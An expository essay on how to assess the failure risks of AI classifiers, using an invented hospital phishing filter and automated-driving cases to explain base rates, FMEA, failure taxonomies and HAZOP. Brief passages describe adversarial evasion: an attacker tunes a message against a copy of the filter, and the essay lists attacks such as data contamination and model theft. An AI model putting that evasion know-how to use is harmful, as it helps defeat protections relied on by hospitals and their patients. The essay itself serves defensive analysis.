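# Assessing how AI classifiers can fail: misclassification, adversarial attack, severity and likelihood

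## Classifiers, their errors, and what a risk assessment asks

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Mail filters separate legitimate messages from phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into handing over a password or opening a harmful file. Airport scanners sort X-ray images of bags by whether the bag contains a weapon, and software in cars distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs. Most such classifiers learn their rules from examples that people have labelled. All classifiers make mistakes, many because the task is difficult and some because someone deliberately caused them.

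A risk assessment of an AI classifier is an organised attempt to state in advance how it could fail, how much harm each failure could do and how often to expect it, and to decide whether anyone needs to act. Engineers developed many of the methods for weapons and aircraft, where parts wear out and break. A classifier can fail even when every part works, so applying these methods to classifiers takes some care.

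Consider a hospital that runs a phishing filter on its incoming mail. The hospital, the filter and every figure about them are invented.

### From a score to a decision

The filter begins by turning a message into a list of numbers, its features. One feature might be 1 if the visible text of a link differs from the address it leads to, and 0 otherwise. Another might be 1 if the sender's internet domain is less than a week old. In logistic regression, one of the simplest designs, the filter multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ that comes from the labelled examples, adds the results to a starting value $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

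$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$$

Suppose the starting value is −4, the mismatched link has a weight of 3 and the new domain has a weight of 2.5. A message with both features has $z = 1.5$ and a score of 0.82. A message with only the mismatched link has $z = -1$ and a score of 0.27. Large neural networks replace the weighted sum with many layers of arithmetic but still output a number. When there are more than two categories, as with road signs, the system usually computes a score for each and picks the category with the highest one.

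A phishing classifier's score of 0.82 can be read as a probability only if about 82% of the messages that score around 0.82 are phishing. Many classifiers don't meet this condition until someone adjusts them to do so.

The filter needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. It quarantines every message that scores at or above the threshold and delivers the rest. Suppose six legitimate messages score 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and four phishing messages score 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.4 catches all four phishing messages but also quarantines the legitimate one at 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.65 delivers that legitimate message, but also delivers the phishing message at 0.45. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because one legitimate message scores higher than one phishing message.

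Real mail behaves the same way on a larger scale. Where the scores of phishing and legitimate mail overlap, lowering the threshold misses fewer attacks but quarantines more legitimate mail, and raising it does the reverse. A threshold of zero would miss no phishing but would also stop every legitimate message. Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each error does. To reduce both errors at once, the hospital needs a score that separates the two groups better.

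### Four outcomes, and why the base rate matters

Every message is either phishing or legitimate, and the filter either quarantines or delivers it, so there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a phishing message in quarantine, and a true negative is a legitimate message in the inbox. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier wrongly flags, here a legitimate message in quarantine. A false negative is an input that the classifier should have flagged but didn't, here a phishing message in the inbox.

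The hospital receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% (the base rate) are phishing. The filter misses 2% of the phishing messages and quarantines 0.1% of the legitimate ones. So each day it lets 10 of the 500 phishing messages reach an inbox and quarantines about 100 of the 99,500 legitimate messages.

| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 490 (true positives) | about 100 (false positives) | about 590 |
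| Delivered | 10 (false negatives) | about 99,400 (true negatives) | about 99,410 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Each error rate uses the counts in one column of this table. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by all phishing messages, 10/500 or 2%. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by all legitimate messages, 100/99,500 or 0.1%. Precision uses the top row and is the share of quarantined messages that are phishing, 490/590 or 83%.

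With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one in six of the messages the filter quarantines is there by mistake. The filter receives so much legitimate mail that even 0.1% of it is a sizable number compared with the few hundred attacks. People often misread the rate as meaning that only one quarantined message in a thousand is a mistake.

Overall accuracy, the share of messages that the filter sorts correctly, hides all this. The hospital's filter is 99.89% accurate, which is only slightly higher than the 99.5% accuracy of a filter that delivered every message, including phishing.

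If phishing falls to 0.05% of the mail and the filter stays the same, 50 phishing messages arrive each day. The filter catches 49 and misses one. It still quarantines about 100 legitimate messages, since there is about as much legitimate mail as before. Precision falls to 49/149, or about 33%. A technician who goes through the quarantine now finds about two false alarms for every real attack, whereas before there were about five real attacks for every false alarm.

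The general rule, with $\pi$ for the base rate, $m$ for the false negative rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

With this filter, precision drops below one half once phishing makes up less than about 0.1% of the mail. But a vendor who tested the same filter on a collection in which half the messages were phishing could truthfully report a precision of 99.9%. Precision depends on both the classifier and the mail it filters, so a figure measured in one place is a poor guide to precision in another with a different base rate.

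The filter's error rates carry over to new conditions better than its precision does, but they can change too. The calculation above assumes that the 50 remaining phishing messages are as easy to catch as the 500 were. If the crude messages have disappeared and the careful ones remain, the filter will miss more than 2% of them.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Ten missed messages a day are errors, but they have not yet caused anyone a loss. Safety engineers define harm as the injury or loss itself, and a hazard as a situation that can lead to it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

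ISO/IEC say the probability of harm depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event then occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. At the hospital, the exposure is the ten messages delivered each day. The hazardous event is a nurse typing her password into a fake login page. The hospital may still avoid harm, for instance if its IT staff lock the account before the thief opens the patient records. The filter's false negative rate affects only the exposure, so two hospitals with identical filters can run quite different risks.

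False positives also have consequences beyond the initial error. For example, if a filter quarantines an email containing an urgent laboratory result, a doctor may treat the patient without it.

Definitions of harm vary in breadth. The ISO/IEC definition covers damage to human health, property and the environment, but does not mention stolen data. The AI Act's list of serious incidents also includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, so a leak of patient records fits there more easily. A hospital that took the ISO/IEC definition literally could leave out such a leak, the loss it fears most. For a phishing filter, it is sensible to count as harm any injury or loss that matters to the people affected.

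*Risk levels*, an account of the AI Act by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists email spam filters among the applications that present no particular risk. That seems fair for spam filters as a class, since a missed advertisement does little harm. But it does not cover the harm to a particular hospital when a missed email leads to a stolen password that opens the records system.

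### Identify, analyse, evaluate

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is the standard account of how an organisation should handle risks of every kind. It defines risk more broadly than the safety guide does, as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. The safety guide's definition is more convenient for a filter whose failures can only have bad effects, but ISO 31000's three steps of risk assessment are useful with either definition. They are identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating them. A companion standard, IEC 31010, describes techniques for doing so.

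Identifying a risk means finding and describing it. The hospital's list might include "a message that imitates the payroll office reaches an inbox" and "the filter quarantines a laboratory result". ISO asks organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, so the list should include phishing even though the hospital does not control the senders.

Analysis then estimates how large each risk is by considering how likely the event and its consequences are, how bad the consequences would be, and how well the existing controls work. The hospital's analysis would use the ten missed messages a day and whatever the hospital knows about how often staff fall for them. ISO deliberately uses "likelihood" broadly, to cover both measured frequencies and chances that someone has judged, in numbers or in general terms.

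Evaluation compares the results with criteria for how much risk the organisation will take. The hospital may then decide to do nothing more, keep its present controls, add new ones, study the matter further or reconsider its objectives. ISO advises setting the criteria at the beginning and revising them if necessary. Setting them early presumably keeps people from choosing a limit because the result meets it.

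In practice, assessors may return to earlier steps, and not everyone divides the steps the same way. ISO/IEC's safety guide includes hazard identification in analysis, so it has two steps where ISO 31000 has three, but both cover the same work. The hospital cannot be certified to ISO 31000, because ISO offers it only as guidance. ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management* to replace the current text. According to ISO's timetable, the comment period on the committee draft closed in March 2026.

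### Failure mode and effects analysis

The best-known technique for the first two steps is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which uses a worksheet to list the ways a system can fail and the causes and effects of each. It grew out of reliability work in the US military in the 1940s and 1950s. The armed forces issued a written procedure in 1949, NASA contractors used versions of it by the early 1960s, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. Barsalou (2024) notes in *75 Years of FMEAs* that histories of the method disagree. Some credit Ford with inventing it in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then. The classic worksheet is in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Each line names an item and its function, a way it can fail, the probable causes, and the phase of operation in which the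 failure occurs. It also records the effects on the item, the next level up and the whole system, how an operator would notice the failure, what would compensate for it, and how severe it is. Many later versions add numerical ratings and multiply them into a single risk priority number.

A line for the hospital might list the filter as the item and keeping phishing out of inboxes as its function. The filter fails by delivering a phishing message, because the message resembles nothing in the mail used to build the filter. The immediate effect is a fraudulent message in an inbox, the next is a stolen password, and the last is an intruder in the records system. The hospital notices the failure if somebody reports the message. A second login step, such as a code on the employee's phone, may compensate for the failure.

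Filling in that line is not hard, but the method was designed for other machines. The Department of Defense stated that its 1980 standard does not apply to software. The department referred analysts to a handbook for the failure rates of electronic parts, and no such handbook exists for phishing filters.

### Errors that have rates, and people who make choices

For ordinary errors, the hospital can make up for the missing handbook by measuring. Its staff can check a sample of messages by hand, count the mistakes and estimate how many to expect next month. The estimate will have a margin of error and will become less accurate as the mail changes, but the filter does have a real error rate on that stream of mail to estimate.

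The filter's average miss rate doesn't predict how often a deliberate attacker will get through. Suppose he buys a copy of the same product, rewrites his message until the copy lets it through, and sends it to fifty employees. If the hospital's filter matches his copy, all fifty messages will arrive, rather than the one that a 2% miss rate would suggest. The 2% was an average over the phishing that came in during the measurement, and his message differs from that average because he tailored it to pass the filter. He can also choose when to attack, perhaps on a holiday weekend when few of the IT staff are at work, and whom to target, perhaps the people whose passwords give access to the most systems. Likelihood and severity then rise together, whereas for ordinary errors an analyst can often estimate them separately.

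This distinction is a little less clear for phishing, because every phishing message comes from someone with bad intentions. But most of these senders are trying to fool readers in general and have never thought about this hospital's filter. Their messages arrive in volume and the filter misses a fairly steady share of them, so the hospital can treat those misses as ordinary errors, but a sender who studies the filter is a harder case.

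ISO says that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which becomes a problem when the consequences are severe, and it recommends combining several techniques. The Department of Defense had used a separate analysis for deliberate attack, which estimates how much damage a system would sustain from given levels of hostile fire and whether it could keep operating afterwards. That analysis assumes the system has been hit, so the analyst does not have to estimate how often an enemy would shoot. A hospital that wants to know its risk also has to estimate how often it would be attacked.

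## What counts as a failure mode of a classifier

When a pump stops, it is usually clear what to enter in each column of an FMEA worksheet. It is less clear with a classifier, because people can describe the same incident as poor training data, a missed message or a data breach. All three descriptions may be correct, but only the missed message is a failure mode. The poor training data is its cause, and the data breach is its effect.

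### From too few examples to lost records

Suppose criminals start putting their links in QR codes, the square barcodes that phone cameras read, so that the text of a message contains no link. The cause of the failure is that the labelled examples the hospital's filter learned from include very few such messages. The failure mode is that the filter delivers phishing messages whose only link is in a QR code. The effects are that a nurse who scans one of the codes gives away her password and an intruder gets into the records system. The harm is the loss of the patients' records.

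It helps to distinguish the cause of a failure, the failure itself and its consequences because safeguards act at different points. Adding QR-code messages to the training examples addresses the cause. A rule that quarantines every message with a QR code prevents the failure but leaves the classifier's weakness in place, and it also stops some legitimate mail. A second login step doesn't stop the message but may keep the intruder out.

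The same failure mode can have other causes. A technician might have set the threshold too high, or the software that reads images might have crashed. One cause can also produce several failure modes. If nearly all the training examples are in English, the filter may both miss phishing in Polish and quarantine ordinary Polish emails.

The column an event belongs in also depends on what the assessor is analysing. The delivered message is the failure mode of the filter, but in an analysis of the hospital's login system it is one of the causes of a different failure mode, a stranger getting in. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) treats the failure modes of a part as potential causes in the analysis of the whole.

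*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a language model that reviewed patients' medicines and found 178 failures among 148 patients. The researchers distinguished the reasons for each failure from the form it took. A clinician then rated the likely harm of each failure, from none to death, assuming that someone followed the system's recommendation without checking it.

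*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing failures of AI in hospitals, adds the trigger, the condition that exposes a weakness. A classifier's weakness has no visible effect until the right input arrives, so the hospital's filter could have run for years without anyone noticing that it handled QR codes badly.

### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the steps that lead to a safety-related failure. Limits in the training data or the design leave the trained model with an insufficiency, such as poor performance on inputs unlike its training examples. Certain inputs trigger the insufficiency, and the model produces a wrong output. Other software then processes that output, perhaps by checking it against radar. A safety-related failure occurs only if this software does not compensate enough and the wrong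 output can lead to an unsafe action.

Burton applies the model to a system that recognises pedestrians for an automated car. In any sequence of N images, the system must detect each pedestrian within a critical range reliably and precisely enough to avoid a collision. Missing a pedestrian in one image does not necessarily violate this requirement. Engineers have to choose N and the other limits for the particular car.

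In his worksheet, Burton traces similar errors to different causes. The system may miss a pedestrian because the network is sensitive to small changes in the image, and training on deliberately altered images may help. It may also miss one because the training data did not cover enough situations, which calls for a more balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors. Accidental patterns in the training data may lead the system to detect a pedestrian who isn't there, and a plausibility check can catch some of those errors. Burton points out that there may be no effective check for misses while the car is running. In that case, engineers may prefer a model that misses fewer people but raises more false alarms, since later software can filter out many of them.

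Burton uses "failure mode" for the insufficiency inside the model. For a hospital that buys a finished filter, it is more practical to use the term for what the filter does, because the hospital can see that QR-code messages reach inboxes but may have to guess why. The insufficiency is then treated as a cause.

Failure modes can be divided broadly or finely. "The filter misses phishing" is too broad to act on, while a list of every missed message would never end. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups incidents under one failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent them. A QR code from a fake bank and one from a fake payroll office therefore belong together, because software that reads the codes could catch both. A fraudulent message from a colleague's hijacked account needs a different mitigation, so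 it belongs to a different failure mode. The mitigation has to be specific, because a technician who read every message by hand might catch all three, which would put them in the same failure mode.

### Whether a statistical error is a failure

Some engineers doubt that FMEA suits classifiers. They argue that FMEA assumes parts work until they break, whereas a classifier gives wrong answers while working exactly as built. On this view, its errors are not failures, so there is nothing for an FMEA to list. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* makes the related complaint that safety engineers have learned to look mainly for failing components, so they can overlook a car that misinterprets good sensor data.

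Some failures come from parts that break, but ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in cars, also deals with errors that were there from the start. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the standard distinguishes random hardware errors, which occur unpredictably during a part's life, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing or something similar. For software, it considers only systematic errors. A program does not wear out, so a bug that causes a crash today may have been there since the program was installed. The standard requires analyses such as FMEA to find out how faults lead to harmful failures (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017), so car engineers were already looking for failures in things that had not broken.

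A classifier can make mistakes even when it is working as designed. Training looks for weights that produce few mistakes on the examples, and it may be that no weights avoid them all. The hospital's filter delivers ten phishing messages on a day when its computers are running perfectly. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

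The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the argument uses "working" in two senses. The filter carries out its arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't keep that particular phishing message out of the inbox, which is what the hospital needs it to do. A footbridge that matches its drawings but collapses under an ordinary crowd has failed, even if the builders made no mistake. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) likewise treats any negation of a function's description as a failure mode of that function.

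When listing what can go wrong, it is safer to count each missed phishing message as a failure, because one can be enough to lose the records. This applies even if the hospital knowingly bought a filter with a 2% miss rate and so expects ten misses a day. Similarly, a shop may accept that one light bulb in a hundred arrives dead, but the dead bulb still fails to light the room. Burton's pedestrian system counts as failing only when its errors exceed the agreed limits, which is a reasonable definition for deciding whether a system is good enough.

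*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* adds that machine learning has random errors as well as systematic ones. The hospital's filter always gives the same message the same score, so the randomness comes mostly from not knowing which messages will arrive. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly defines a road-sign detector's probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to randomly drawn images, then treats that share like the breakdown rate of an ordinary part.

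Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning has its own kinds of faults, for example in the training set, but no failure modes of its own, because any fault leads to a wrong output for some input, as with most other software. They conclude that the existing rules for failure analysis apply. They may be right, but a worksheet that lists only "wrong output" would not help the assessor. A classifier for ten road signs can mistake one sign for another in 90 ways, and the assessor still has to consider which inputs cause each mistake and which mistakes matter.

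FMEA also has trouble with failures that involve several parts at once. According to PTC's *Limitations of FMEAs*, it examines each failure mode separately and assumes that everything else works, so it gives limited insight into timing and multiple failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example in which no single part seems to have failed. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. Pan, Hong and Xie keep FMEA but extend it to the connections between parts.

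*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) concludes more optimistically that a machine learning system fits smoothly into an FMEA of a clinical process. Its simplified worksheet uses generic ratings, so it shows that the columns can be filled in, but not that the result would catch the failures that matter. The argument against FMEA doesn't hold as a claim about what the word "failure" means, but it is stronger as a warning that an assessor who lists parts one by one will miss some problems.

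### Cases that are hard to label

A wrong label can be harmless. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) describe a car that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring it to stop for a different sign that also requires it to stop. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, would call the wrong label an error and keep "failure" for a malfunction of the whole car. The mix-up is not a failure if the label is used only for stopping, because the car stops either way, but it would be one if the car also used the label to update a map of road signs.

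A filter that lets a phishing message through has failed even if a nurse deletes the message unread. The message did no harm only because of what the nurse did, and the next nurse may click on it. An assessor who recorded only the messages that led to a stolen password would understate how often the filter fails.

Conversely, a correct label can still lead to harm. In the system that Campean and colleagues studied, a camera reads speed limit signs and the car adjusts its speed. The system reports the speed limit and the distance to where it begins. It can read the limit correctly but get the distance wrong, so the car slows down too late. Similarly, the hospital's filter might correctly identify a phishing message a minute after the mail server has delivered it. If the function includes a time limit, a late answer is a failure even when the label is correct.

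Harm can occur without any failure of the classifier. Salay and colleagues discuss drivers who stop watching the road because the automatic steering seems so good. The steering has not malfunctioned, but the driver may be too slow to intervene when it does. They recommend widening the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262 to include such cases. At the hospital, staff might come to trust anything that reaches the inbox. That belongs in the risk assessment, but recording it as a misclassification would be misleading.

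People may also disagree about an input's true category. For example, a hospital may send its staff imitation phishing messages as an exercise. These look like phishing but do no damage, and a filter that quarantines them spoils the exercise. Suppose reviewers agree that 100 messages are phishing and disagree about five more. The filter missed two of the 100 and delivered all five disputed messages. Its miss rate is 2% if those five are legitimate and 7 out of 105, or 6.7%, if they are phishing. Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one without saying so.

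More careful definitions can settle some disputes, though probably not all. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot fully define categories such as "pedestrian" with rules and also need examples. Partial rules are still useful. For example, a car can reject some false detections using only the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall.

An input may also fit none of the categories. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are absent from many data sets used to train detectors. A detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A scooter can travel much faster than someone on foot, so a car that predicts walking pace may misjudge where the rider will be. The failure lies in the list of categories, which has no correct label for the detector to choose, and the remedy is to add a category or allow the answer "unknown".

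The hospital's two categories cover every message in principle, but the filter can't open password-protected attachments, so it has little evidence to use when the harmful content is inside one. If the hospital requires messages with these attachments to go to a technician, delivering one is a failure even when it turns out to be legitimate.

### One missed image and ten in a row

When a system classifies video, a single error may be harmless and a run of errors fatal. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped lorry needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as it can, at 8 metres per second squared. Its camera takes ten images a second, so the car travels 1.5 metres between images. The lorry first comes within detection range 25 metres ahead. If the system misses the lorry in one image, the car still has 23.5 metres and stops in time. If it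 misses the lorry in ten images in a row, the car has 10 metres left and hits the lorry at about 8 metres per second.

Engineers can work backwards from the collision to see what the detector must achieve. This car has almost 11 metres to spare, so it can tolerate seven missed images at the start but not eight. The failure mode to put in the worksheet is therefore a sequence of errors, "misses a stopped vehicle in eight or more successive images", together with the speed and distance at which this matters. Several shorter gaps may use up the same margin if the car releases its brakes each time it loses track of the lorry. Software that remembers the lorry for a few images can cover only short gaps.

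An assessor cannot work out from the average miss rate alone how often a detector misses several images in a row. If the detector misses 5% of images and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten particular images in a row is about one in ten trillion. But successive images look nearly the same, so whatever hid a lorry in one will probably hide it in the next. If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the chance rises to about one in fifty, even though the average miss rate is still 5%.

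*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses a K-of-M gate to combine the misses in individual images. This is a standard calculation for a system that fails when at least K of its M parts fail. The simplest version assumes that the parts fail independently. That assumption is doubtful for video from a single camera, and it would underestimate the chance of system failure. Burton recommends examining the distribution of errors as well as their number, since later software may filter out scattered errors but be less able to detect consecutive ones.

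### Three taxonomies

Several groups have published lists of failures that can help an assessor identify how a classifier might fail. The lists differ mainly in which part of the chain from cause to harm they describe.

Siva Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft and Harvard, list eleven intentional failures, caused by attacks on the system, and six unintentional ones. The attacks include altering an input, contaminating the training data and stealing a copy of the model. The unintentional failures include distributional shift, where the system meets conditions unlike those of its tests, and common corruptions such as blurred or tilted images. For each attack, they record whether it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. A failure can therefore involve no wrong label. For example, an attacker might recover private messages that the hospital had used to train its filter. They also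 find that seven of the eleven attacks need not violate access rules in the traditional sense, since the attacker can use the system much as an ordinary customer would.

However, the list mixes causes with failure modes. "Incomplete testing" is a reason nobody noticed a weakness, rather than something the classifier does. Two of the six unintentional failures concern systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, so they do not apply to a phishing filter trained on labelled examples. The most ordinary error is a false alarm on a legitimate message that happens to resemble phishing, and the closest entry for it is the oddly named "natural adversarial examples".

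The car industry's list begins with the function. The US Automotive Industry Action Group and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (known together as AIAG-VDA) published a handbook in 2019 with seven ways in which a function can fail. Campean and colleagues adapted it to systems with AI components and added an eighth. They also dropped two types for outputs that are categories, on the ground that a degraded or excessive label is simply an incorrect one, which they class as partial function. Applied to the hospital's filter, with invented examples, the list looks like this:

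| Type of failure | Phishing filter |
|---|---|
| No function | The filter stops and mail passes unchecked |
| Partial function | The filter gives a wrong label |
| Degraded function | Dropped for labels |
| Intermittent function | The filter skips some messages at busy times |
| Unintended function | The filter removes mail after a technician has switched it off |
| Exceeding function | Dropped for labels |
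| Delayed function | The right label comes after delivery |
| Early function (added) | The label comes before the attachment scan has finished |

This list is useful because engineers can apply it before anyone has chosen a design, and because it prompts them to think about timing. It is less useful for classifiers, since nearly all the interesting errors fall into one row. Missing a phishing message and quarantining an urgent laboratory result are both wrong labels, but their consequences have little in common. Dropping "degraded function" also loses a useful distinction, because a filter that slowly gets worse as the mail changes needs a different response from one that has always made the same mistakes. The list also leaves out causes, so it does not distinguish accidents from attacks.

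Sämann and colleagues name five weaknesses within the neural network: poor generalisation to data unlike the training examples, poor robustness to disturbances such as dirt on the lens, a lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as a pedestrian of impossible size, and inefficiency, which includes taking too long to compute an answer. The list helps an engineer decide what to repair, but it leaves out what the car does with a wrong answer and who might get hurt. The categories also differ somewhat in kind, since a lack of explainability does not itself produce a wrong label but makes the reason for one harder to find.

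The five concerns are presented as a comprehensive list of neural networks' weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues later listed fourteen concerns, including the difficulty of specifying everything a car may encounter and problems in how engineers analyse and test a network. Many of the additions lie outside the network, which suggests that an assessor should look beyond it but does not prove that the original five were incomplete as a list of the network's own weaknesses.

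The QR-code message falls under a different heading in each taxonomy. Siva Kumar and colleagues would probably class it as distributional shift, and Sämann and colleagues as poor generalisation. It is partial function in the car industry's list. If the hospital learned that the sender had used a QR code to get past this filter, Siva Kumar and colleagues would count it as an attack, and Sämann and colleagues might move it to poor robustness. It would still be partial function in the car industry's list, because the filter did the same thing in both cases.

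## How failure modes are found

A taxonomy lists types of failure, but an assessor still has to find the particular ways a given classifier could fail. The assessor can work from the bottom up, starting with something that could go wrong in one part of the system and following its effects until they reach people, or from the top down, starting with the harm and working back to its possible causes. FMEA works from the bottom up, so lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call it a forward search.

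*Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, covers fifteen methods. VDA accepts that nobody can identify every risk, but expects an analysis to cover the most critical ones. Before starting, analysts need a description of what the software should do, how well it must do it and which part of the system does what. For the hospital, that description would cover the filter, the mail server and the technician who reviews the quarantine.

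### Starting from the wrong labels

One way to apply FMEA to a classifier is to treat each pair of a true category and a wrongly assigned one as a separate failure mode. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki developed such a method for automated driving in *A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* (2019). The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a version of FMEA specific to classification that identifies failure modes and risk levels in a car's perception models.

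When a classifier confuses two classes, the consequences can depend on which one is the true class. If a car labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it may drive into a junction without stopping. If it labels a speed limit sign as a stop sign, it may brake for no reason and the driver behind may hit it. A single count of how often the system confuses the two signs would not distinguish between these errors.

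The hospital's filter has only two categories and therefore only two pairs, which is too few to be useful. The assessor can split the true categories according to what the hospital would lose. The assigned categories don't need splitting, because the mail server does only two things with a message. Each line of the worksheet then follows one kind of message from the wrong label to its effect:

| What the message really is | Wrong label | What happens to it | Possible effect |
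|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a fake login page | Legitimate | Delivered | A thief gets a password |
| False invoice | Legitimate | Delivered | The hospital pays a thief |
| Infected attachment | Legitimate | Delivered | Ward computers stop working |
| Laboratory result | Phishing | Quarantined | A doctor treats a patient without it |
| Recall of a faulty medicine | Phishing | Quarantined | Nurses go on giving the medicine |
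| Conference advertisement | Phishing | Quarantined | Almost none |

This method is good at finding failures like the misclassified recall notice, which few people would think of when asked how a phishing filter could hurt someone. An assessor who goes through the kinds of legitimate mail one at a time will come to recall notices, and may notice that they look a lot like phishing because they come from an outside sender, are urgent, and ask the reader to follow a link.

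In the hardware procedure NASA describes, analysts consider the worst potential consequence of each failure mode. This rule is sensible while they are compiling the list, before they rate the failures, since it keeps them from dropping the recall notice just because most recalls are minor.

The filter's worksheet is short, but one for 43 kinds of road sign would need 1,806 lines, one for each way of mistaking one sign for another. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, suggest first identifying the pairs that an image classifier is most prone to confuse. That would shorten the work, but the most common confusions are not necessarily the most dangerous. It is safer to group the pairs by what the car would do, for example putting all the mistakes that make it fail to stop together, and then look for the likely confusions within each group.

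### Starting from how the classifier is built

Factories use a process FMEA to examine each step of making a product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply it to machine learning by treating the trained model as the product. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a company that develops automated driving. They divide the work into eleven steps: requesting data, collecting it, bringing it into storage, validating it, preprocessing it, training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it, and analysing feedback from its use. For each step they list possible failures and ways to prevent them. The table gives one example from each of five steps:

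| Step | Possible failure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request data | Requests come late, so the model learns from outdated data | State the season, place and conditions of collection |
| Train the model | The model fits its training examples but does badly on others | Check it on different subsets of the data |
| Deploy the model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Keep a way to return to the previous version |
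| Validate the model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent set |
| Analyse feedback | Performance gets worse unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

The worksheet has the usual columns for severity, occurrence and detection, and uses short prompts to suggest causes. For preprocessing, the prompt "missing" suggests badly handled missing values, "incorrect" suggests wrongly scaled numbers, and "too little" suggests features that were never constructed.

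This approach can explain a failure that other methods only describe. In the QR-code example, an analyst who asks what could go wrong at the data-request step may realise that nobody asked for messages with links inside images. The hospital bought its filter, so it can't inspect these steps, but it can ask the vendor about each one.

However, an analyst who knows that a step could go wrong still doesn't know which labels will be wrong. "Insufficient data" could mean too few QR codes or too few messages in Polish, and these could lead to quite different harms. The severity column is hard to fill in without knowing which labels are affected, so the process FMEA works better alongside an analysis of the outputs than as a replacement for it.

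Some of the suggested remedies also fit poorly. For inadequate features, Schmitt and colleagues recommend recording every transformation of the data. These records help trace the problem afterwards, but they do not supply the missing feature. Schmitt and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate the method's benefits, so for now it is better regarded as a thorough checklist than as a proven way to make classifiers safer.

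### Guide words

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to look for hazards. They take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. These prompts are called guide words. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts them to systems that recognise what is around a vehicle. "No or not" becomes a failure to identify something relevant, and "other than" becomes a wrong classification, such as taking a pedestrian for a fixed object. "Late" means identifying something too late for the vehicle to behave safely.

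They added "intermittent" for cases where the system identifies an object, loses it and identifies it again. One reason was the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software changed its classification of her several times in the seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not properly predict that she was crossing the road. An analyst who checked only whether the final label was right could easily miss this failure.

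To apply the method, the analyst describes a driving situation and chooses a function and a piece of information that the function needs. For each guide word, the analyst then records the deviation, the hazard, the consequences, the possible causes and any resulting safety requirement. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, the function is keeping a car in the centre of its lane and the information is the position of the lane markings. Applying the guide word "more" gives a deviation in which the camera system detects markings that aren't there. The danger this creates depends on the road. On a motorway, the car may drift across lanes of traffic moving in the same direction, while on an ordinary main road it may drift into oncoming traffic.

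Some deviations are harmless. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing lorry, which they think was unlikely to be dangerous because the false image would disappear as the car moved on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. This error could be more dangerous, because a car that slows for a nonexistent light may be hit from behind.

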